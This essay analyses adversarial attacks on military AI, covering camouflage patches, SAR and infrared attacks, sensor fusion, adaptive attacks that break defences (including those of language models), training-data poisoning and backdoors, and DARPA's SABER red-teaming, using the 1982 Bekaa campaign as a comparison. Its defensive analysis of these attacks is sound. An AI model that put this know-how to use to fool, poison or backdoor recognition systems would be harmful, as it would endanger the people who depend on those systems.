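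For intercepted communications, the researchers tested software that identifies speakers of Mandarin. It was right 82 per cent of the time on ordinary recordings and 70 per cent after a sophisticated adversarial attack. Adding plain static reduced its accuracy to 56 per cent, and lowering the recording's sampling rate reduced it to 32 per cent. This supports their view that simpler methods often work better, but the comparison put the adversarial attack at a disadvantage, because its inventors had designed it against software that transcribes speech. When the researchers sent recordings over a real radio, the noise made automatic transcription fail for both altered and unaltered speech.

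Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic papers imply. They could not reproduce some published attacks and suspected that the papers included only the best examples. Their evidence is good for printed patches seen from high altitude but weaker for everything else, because they tested only a few of the many possible models and attacks.

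### Combining sensors, and the missing decoys

The main recommendation for defenders was to combine evidence from several kinds of sensor, which is called sensor fusion, because a printed patch that confuses a camera does not affect a radar.

How much a system gains from combining sensors depends on how many of them the attacker can affect. Suppose a camera, an infrared sensor and a radar each detect a vehicle 90 per cent of the time, independently, and the system reports it when at least two agree. The system then finds the vehicle 97 per cent of the time. If an adversarial patch cuts the camera's rate to 20 per cent, the system still finds the vehicle about 85 per cent of the time. But if the attacker can cut all three rates to 20 per cent, the system finds it only 10 per cent of the time, less often than any one sensor would alone.

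Sensors can also fail together without an attack. In March 2018 an Uber test car with a camera, a radar and a laser scanner killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. In the last 5.6 seconds before impact, its software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times and each time discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that a system should keep tracking an object even while it is unsure what the object is. Shaza Arif, writing in The Forge in 2025, also recommends independent types of sensor, but warns that tampered data from one source can damage the combined picture.

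A system could instead report a vehicle when any one sensor detects it. In the example, an attacker who had weakened all three sensors would then escape notice only about half the time. But a decoy would have to fool only one sensor, which may make the system easy to provoke.

In 1982, Israel's decoys made Syrian crews react to aircraft that were not there. Zhang and colleagues studied only the opposite problem of hiding something real. They left decoys for later work, citing limited time and resources and their sponsor's preference, so their reassuring conclusion does not cover the kind of attack most like Israel's. They do note that enough false alarms could overwhelm the people who check them and force the defender to ignore the AI, but also that each decoy would give the defender a new example for retraining.

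An attacker may need less inside knowledge to use decoys than to use hidden patterns. The Syrian radars correctly reported a large echo from the Samson, which did not exploit any flaw in them. Similarly, a good dummy tank could make a classifier report a tank even if the attacker knew nothing about the model. The attacker would still need to know how the enemy acts on such a report.

### Attacks that take the defence into account

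The hardest test of a defence is an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows about the defence and designs the attack to get past it. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested 11 defences against 94 types of patch in images of people. Without a defence, the patches reduced the detectors' average score to about 31 out of 100. The best defences raised it to about 76, though one of these took about 30 seconds per image, far too slow for live video. Attacks adapted to a defence could substantially bypass it, but defences that used complex or partly random models, or that looked for properties common to all patches, resisted these attacks relatively well.

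The same thing happened with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adapted attacks fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences, and that researchers no longer test most defences of this kind against strong adaptive attacks.

A defence's published success rate may therefore overstate how well it would work against an enemy who had studied it. RAND's five cases varied what the attacker knew about the model, but knowledge of the defence could matter more. An army can keep its defences secret, much as an air force keeps its jamming methods secret, but it cannot easily show that they would still work if an enemy learned about them. NIST says most protections are used because they seem to work, and they have no mathematical proof of security.

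Greater distance still helps the defender. Zheng and colleagues also printed 30 patches and photographed them with a phone, and detection scores rose from 60 to 85 per cent as the distance increased to nine metres. RAND had found the same weakness on a larger scale.

Research on attacking military types of sensor has advanced, though much of it remains in simulation. In the radar study, Lemeire and colleagues removed one of the attacker's main difficulties, the need to know the radar's viewing angle. Using four simulated reflectors and full knowledge of the model, they fooled a classifier 69.1 per cent of the time. They also argue that people find SAR images hard to read and so depend on software, which gives an attacker less need to make the reflectors inconspicuous. This partly answers RAND's objection, although simple software can still pick out bright spots. According to Lemeire and colleagues,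 nobody had yet physically demonstrated an attack on a SAR recognition system. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026) reports an attack that transfers between different model designs, but describes only a "potential for physical realization".

Infrared work has gone further towards usable equipment. *AdvDyn* (2026) describes a patch whose heat pattern the user can change after putting it in place. In principle, this could help because no single fixed pattern suits every distance and background. Changing the pattern does not help if it is too small for the camera to resolve, so the patch would need to be tested from aircraft at realistic distances.

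### Corrupting what the system learns

In a poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or alters some training examples. One version plants a backdoor, which makes the trained model err when a particular pattern appears. NIST notes that the attacker has to get the pattern into the training data and later put it in front of the deployed system.

Poisoning the training data could partly solve the problem that a classifier emits no signals for an attacker to record. The attacker creates a weakness rather than searching for one, and already knows what should trigger it. But the attacker may never find out whether the defender used the poisoned data, filtered them out, or later trained a new model without them. Israel could check its recordings of Syrian radars by sending another drone, but testing a backdoor on the real system might reveal it to the defender.

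Simpson suggests a form of poisoning that needs no access to the enemy's computers. Armed forces have no real data from future wars, so they have to train their systems partly on simulations, which reflect their beliefs about their opponents. An opponent could encourage false beliefs by behaving misleadingly in peacetime. If a system keeps learning from current activity, the opponent could also change what counts as normal. Suppose an air force makes 20 transport flights a day, and an alarm sounds if the daily number reaches twice the previous month's average. If the air force increased its flights by 5 per cent a week, it would pass 40 a day after 15 weeks without setting off the alarm.

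People can be misled this way too, as the Syrians and the PLO reportedly were by Israel's repeated border exercises. Simpson expects the advantage from poisoned data to be brief, because the system would learn from its mistakes once fighting began.

### DARPA's tests of battlefield AI

In 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was setting up a programme to attack military AI under more realistic conditions. According to the programme's web page, *SABER*, nobody had practically demonstrated adversarial attacks in operational settings, and the risks to battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". RAND's reassurance could therefore be wrong, but this uncertainty does not show that the systems are easy to fool.

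The programme's attackers are to target self-driving ground vehicles first and then drones, in field exercises of at least a week each. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) sets out four levels of access to the target, from "white-box" (full knowledge) to "hidden-box" (apparently almost none). Testing these levels would repeat RAND's first experiment, this time on real machines. The attackers may receive a surrogate system to practise on, and they must consider several sensors at once. DARPA also plans to test poisoned data but would not guarantee that the defending team would train on it, and a real attacker would face the same uncertainty.

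Nathaniel Bastian, who managed the programme, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model". An attacker could also interfere with a system's surroundings, sensors or data links. The programme therefore combines physical objects with cyberattacks and electronic warfare, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*. Israel's attack in the Bekaa was a combination of this kind. Bastian said in a DARPA statement that researchers had not fully explored how an enemy might combine attacks on AI.

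The exercises will cover fairly small models that recognise objects or steer vehicles, but not the language models that might advise a commander. The attackers will learn from each exercise, but DARPA ruled out any back-and-forth with the defending team, and the programme does not include improving the defences. The results should therefore be more useful for understanding a prepared first attack than later rounds. They may take some time, since Kitware (2026), one of the contractors, announced its two-year contract only in May 2026.

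## Whether a prepared attack on military AI could be decisive

In June 1982 Israel's advantage over the Syrian batteries had to last only one afternoon, because by then most of the batteries were wrecks. For an attack on military AI to follow the same pattern, five premises would have to hold together:

1. Many deployed systems share the same flaw.
2. The attacker can find the flaw unnoticed.
3. The attacker can trigger it at a chosen time.
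4. The defender cannot detect and correct it in time.
5. The attacker does something lasting in that interval.

Israel met all of them in the Bekaa:

| Premise | 9 June 1982 |
|---|---|
| Shared flaw | Every battery had to transmit to guide its missiles, and most had stayed in one place for a year |
| Found unnoticed | Drones recorded the radars' signals for months, and the Syrians changed little in response |
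| Chosen time | The decoys flew when the strike force was ready |
| No correction in time | Nobody could give the radars new frequencies in two hours |
| Lasting act | Missiles and bombs wrecked 13 to 15 batteries |

The argument fails if any of its five premises fails. If each has an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is about one in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). An attacker can improve these odds by waiting for a good occasion, as Israel did.

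### The same flaw in every copy

Copies of a trained model have the same internal numbers, so they all give the same answer for the same image. Suppose 100 drones carry a classifier that misses 5 per cent of enemy vehicles in tests. If each drone's misses are random, about five drones will miss any given vehicle, and the chance that more than 15 will is well under one in a thousand. But the classifier might instead miss every vehicle with a certain paint scheme, which 5 per cent of the test vehicles had. The test score would be the same, but an enemy that painted all its vehicles that way could hide them from the whole fleet. Real drones look from different angles, so even identical copies would not all fail at the same moment.

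Armed forces have good reasons to use the same software everywhere. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences, most drones on both sides in Ukraine rely on open-source programs such as Betaflight, which configures a drone's flight controller. These programs show how widely one piece of software can spread, although they are not classifiers. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, describes Ukrainian industry moving from a "zoo of drones" towards standard designs, which are easier to supply in large numbers. Separate models also cost more, because each needs its own training and testing.

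Using several different models protects an army less when an attack on one is likely to work on the others. If an army divides its drones equally among three models, an attack that always works on one model and works 20 per cent of the time on the other two would fool 47 per cent of the fleet. In RAND's experiment, an attacker with no inside knowledge did about 85 per cent as much damage as one with full knowledge. At that rate, the attack would fool 90 per cent of the fleet. RAND's attackers could alter every pixel, so the real figure is probably lower. Zhang and colleagues recommend several models that each recognise a target at a different size in the image, because a printed pattern is very unlikely to work at every size. Adding a radar or infrared sensor helps for a similar reason, unless the attacker can deceive that sensor too.

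### When Russia lost Starlink

Many military systems failed together in a recent case, though it did not involve an attack on AI. By early 2026 Russian troops in Ukraine depended heavily on smuggled terminals for Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. Euromaidan Press (2026) reported that they used it for almost all their frontline coordination. They had also begun putting terminals on drones. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026), they first used a long-range BM-35 drone with Starlink on 15 January. On 1 February, at Ukraine's request, SpaceX blocked the Russian terminals.

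A Ukrainian brigade spokesperson then reported fewer Russian assaults and drone flights. Ukrainian forces retook 201 square kilometres between 11 and 15 February, according to Euromaidan Press. The outage was one cause, but Ukraine had also sent additional forces to the area, two brigades by some accounts, as Wilk and Żochowski (2026) report in *Ukrainian counterattacks in Zaporizhzhia Oblast. Day 1455 of the war*. The Atlantic Council's *Ukrainian battlefield gains expose Russia's communications problems* still names Russian command and communications problems as the main reason for Ukraine's gains that spring. In April Russia lost ground overall for the first time since the summer of 2024.

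SpaceX owned the network, so it did not have to discover a flaw in secret. The case is more useful as evidence about what happens after a shared failure. Russian troops must have noticed the outage almost immediately, but this did not help them much because they had no equally good replacement. A Ukrainian drone commander thought they would need about six months to find an alternative.

Russian forces had partial substitutes for Starlink. Kolomychenko (2026), in *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?*, argues that it can be replaced. RFE/RL reported that Russian forces still had other communications and other kinds of drone, though these were slower and less accurate. They also dropped more glide bombs and used mesh networks, in which drones relay one another's signals. By April, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, Russia was distributing more of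 its own compact satellite terminals. The army was weaker for months but kept fighting. A faulty AI model should usually be quicker to replace than a satellite network, so a similar AI failure would probably end sooner once the defender noticed it.

### Keeping a flaw until it is needed

It is hard to find a flaw without being noticed when a system emits no signals and the attacker must work from a surrogate or a captured copy. The flaw may also disappear before the attacker uses it. The signals Israel recorded stayed useful partly because changing a radar required new hardware from Moscow. A model can be updated every week, and an update might remove the flaw by accident. If each weekly update has a 10 per cent chance of doing so, the flaw has about an even chance of lasting seven weeks and a 6 per cent chance of lasting half a year. The attacker would then have to use the flaw soon or keep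 finding new ones.

That 10 per cent is a guess, and it could be much too high. Engineers who retrain a model on mostly the same data may reproduce its flaws. Many armed forces also update their equipment slowly in peacetime. A Ukrainian drone maker told Schwennesen, Hardy and Remler (2026) that Ukrainian firms make changes every week, while European firms need three to five years to certify minor upgrades. The drone maker was describing competitors and may have exaggerated, but a model that nobody is allowed to change for three years would give an attacker almost as much time as the old Soviet radars did.

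The attacker can decide when to put out a decoy or a printed pattern, but not where the defender's cameras will be. Jamming could give the attacker more control. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, found that people in Ukraine keep control of lethal decisions. Most AI at the front does narrower jobs, such as guiding a drone in its final approach when jamming has cut its link to the pilot. An attacker could jam that link just as a decoy came into view, so that the drone would depend on its model and no pilot could correct any mistake the model made.

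This combination of jamming and deception is probably the best case for a prepared attack on battlefield AI, and it resembles what Israel did in the Bekaa. It would not work on drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam. Molloy cites reports of such drones reaching 40 to 50 kilometres.

### How long a correction takes

In 2022 Zhang and colleagues estimated how quickly the US military could respond to an attack on its AI. They based their approach on the electronic warfare of the Second World War, in which it paid to recognise quickly that the enemy had defeated a device, withdraw it and issue a new one. Later reports, mostly from Ukraine, provide a rough check:

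| Step | Estimate in 2022 | Later reports |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the attack | Highly variable | No comparable figure |
| Develop a response | Days to weeks | Two weeks to three months for new drones and defences |
| Install it | Hours for a software update | Hours for a change to a drone's built-in software |
| Train people | Weeks | Two to three months for changes in Russian ground tactics |

The range for new drones and defences comes from Samuel Bendett, a researcher quoted by CEPA, an American policy institute. Other accounts are similar. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) cites Ukrainian commanders who said that drone operations change every two to three weeks. Molloy says that long-range drones undergo major changes every four to six weeks, with smaller changes in between. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a description of Ukrainian products going from prototype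 to the front within weeks.

These reports broadly support the 2022 estimates, though developing a response may take longer than Zhang and colleagues expected. The comparison is rough because the reports mostly describe how often drones change, not how quickly either side responds to a surprise. Many of the changes also involved radios and airframes, which take longer to replace than software. Molloy reports that Ukrainians copied Russia's fibre-optic drones a week after an expert identified them in March 2024. But one manufacturer had already built such a drone in 2022 and found the cable too expensive, and large-scale production of the fibre came only in 2024 and 2025.

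A slow peacetime bureaucracy can cost a military the advantage of being able to update its software quickly. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that an enemy can defeat an American jammer within hours using a free software update, while the American response takes months to get through the purchasing system.

Even the shortest of these estimates is too long for an attack like the one in the Bekaa, because engineers who need days to develop a correction cannot finish it in two hours. A defender under such an attack has to notice that something is wrong and switch to a method it already has.

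### Noticing the attack

Zhang and colleagues write that the time needed to notice an attack varies widely because it depends on luck, spot checks and statistical alerts. In their scenario, people review only the objects that the AI reports, so a reviewer would see a decoy but not a hidden vehicle.

Spot checks can partly close this gap. Suppose staff also look at a random 1 per cent of the images in which the AI found nothing. If the attacker's vehicles appear in 50 of those images, there is a 39 per cent chance that staff will see at least one of them. With 200 images the chance is 87 per cent. A large attack is therefore harder to hide than a small one, provided that staff check the images soon enough and recognise the vehicles.

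An attacker can try to lengthen the delay. Ryan and Singer suggest feeding false information into an enemy's efforts to adapt, for instance by pretending to reveal a weakness. Engineers might then spend days fixing a part of the system that was working properly.

Once people stop trusting the AI, they have to do its work themselves. If software filters 1,000 hours of drone video a day and the staff can watch 50, then without the software they will see only 5 per cent of it. Human control over lethal decisions prevents some mistakes, but it does not give an army enough people to replace the software.

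### What a correction cannot restore

A defender can get a model working again by correcting it, whereas replacing a destroyed air-defence battery takes new vehicles and perhaps a new crew. Retraining is easy enough that Zhang and colleagues think an attacker can use an adversarial attack only once if the defender discovers it.

Deception can still do permanent damage if the attacker acts while it lasts. Defense One's *Ukraine and the future of deception in war* compares the Allied deception before D-Day with Ukraine's invasion of Russia's Kursk region in 2024. In both cases the defenders were in the wrong place when the attack came and did not get back in time after learning the truth. The attacker's gains may be temporary. Russia had retaken nearly all of the Ukrainian-held land in Kursk by the following spring, but both sides' losses of soldiers there were permanent.

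A decoy can also cause a lasting loss without any strike if the defender fires a scarce missile at it. Molloy describes drones in Ukraine that imitate attacks to expose radars and use up interceptors. The loss is smaller when the defender can use an interceptor drone costing $1,000 to $5,000 instead of a missile that may cost millions.

Much depends on what the attacker does with the time, as an invented example shows. An army uses one classifier to sort everything its 20 SAM batteries detect with their sensors. The enemy has found a way to make the classifier label enemy drones as birds, and uses this method at 02:00.

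| Time | No strike planned | Strike drones waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | Classifier reports birds | Classifier reports birds |
| 02:05 | Drones fly over and leave | Drones start hitting radars, about one every three minutes |
| 02:40 | Crews stop using the classifier | Crews stop using the classifier, with 12 radars lost |
| Day 3 | Corrected model works at 20 batteries | Corrected model works at 8 batteries |
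| Month 6 | No lasting loss | Army is still replacing radars |

The explosions might alert the crews sooner, but they would still not know why their screens had shown only birds. The army would still lose 12 radars if the engineers finished the correction in one day instead of three, but it would lose three or four if the crews stopped using the classifier at 02:15. The crews can limit the damage from this attack by changing quickly to another method, since even a quick correction mainly protects against the next one.

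A prepared attack could therefore be decisive, in the narrow sense that the Bekaa attack was, against a force that depends on one model and has no practised substitute. The attacker would need a strike force ready to act before the defender recovered. Without one, the attacker would probably cause some confusion and be unable to use the same method again.

### What a defender can prepare

A defender can make the flaw harder to find. Zhang and colleagues advise protecting a model's internal numbers and training data first, but add that the drawbacks of secrecy should be weighed against its benefit, which was small in their experiment. Crews can also avoid reacting visibly to every strange object, though a crew that ignores too much will miss a real attack. Captured equipment is a more direct risk. Ukrainian forces have recovered and examined a Russian attack drone with a camera and modem,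 and the Institute for the Study of War reports that Russia added explosives to some drones to destroy their Starlink terminals if they came down. An army could protect the models on its drones in the same way.

A reserve is useful only if it does not share the main system's flaw. An older version of the same model may well share it, and RAND's attempt to make spare models by dividing the training data produced weaker models. A model trained on separate data, or a simpler method that does not learn from examples, is more likely to survive the same attack. Engineers can test this by trying every attack they know on the main system and the reserve. The reserve must also be available in large enough numbers. Russia already had mesh networks when it lost Starlink, but had not fitted the necessary modems to every type of drone.

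Kostiuk and colleagues describe how Ukraine came to treat poor connections as normal. Its forces combine several satellite and ground links, and their command software can keep working when parts of it fail. Molloy adds that the forces use civilian phone networks and couriers, and that commanders give subordinates authority in advance in case they lose contact.

Crews who use AI could practise in the same way by working without it, at full speed and without warning. They would learn how many contacts they can handle, and who may order them to stop using the classifier. This takes time away from training with the system they expect to use. Israel made a similar trade-off when it trained some Phantom crews to manage without guided bombs.
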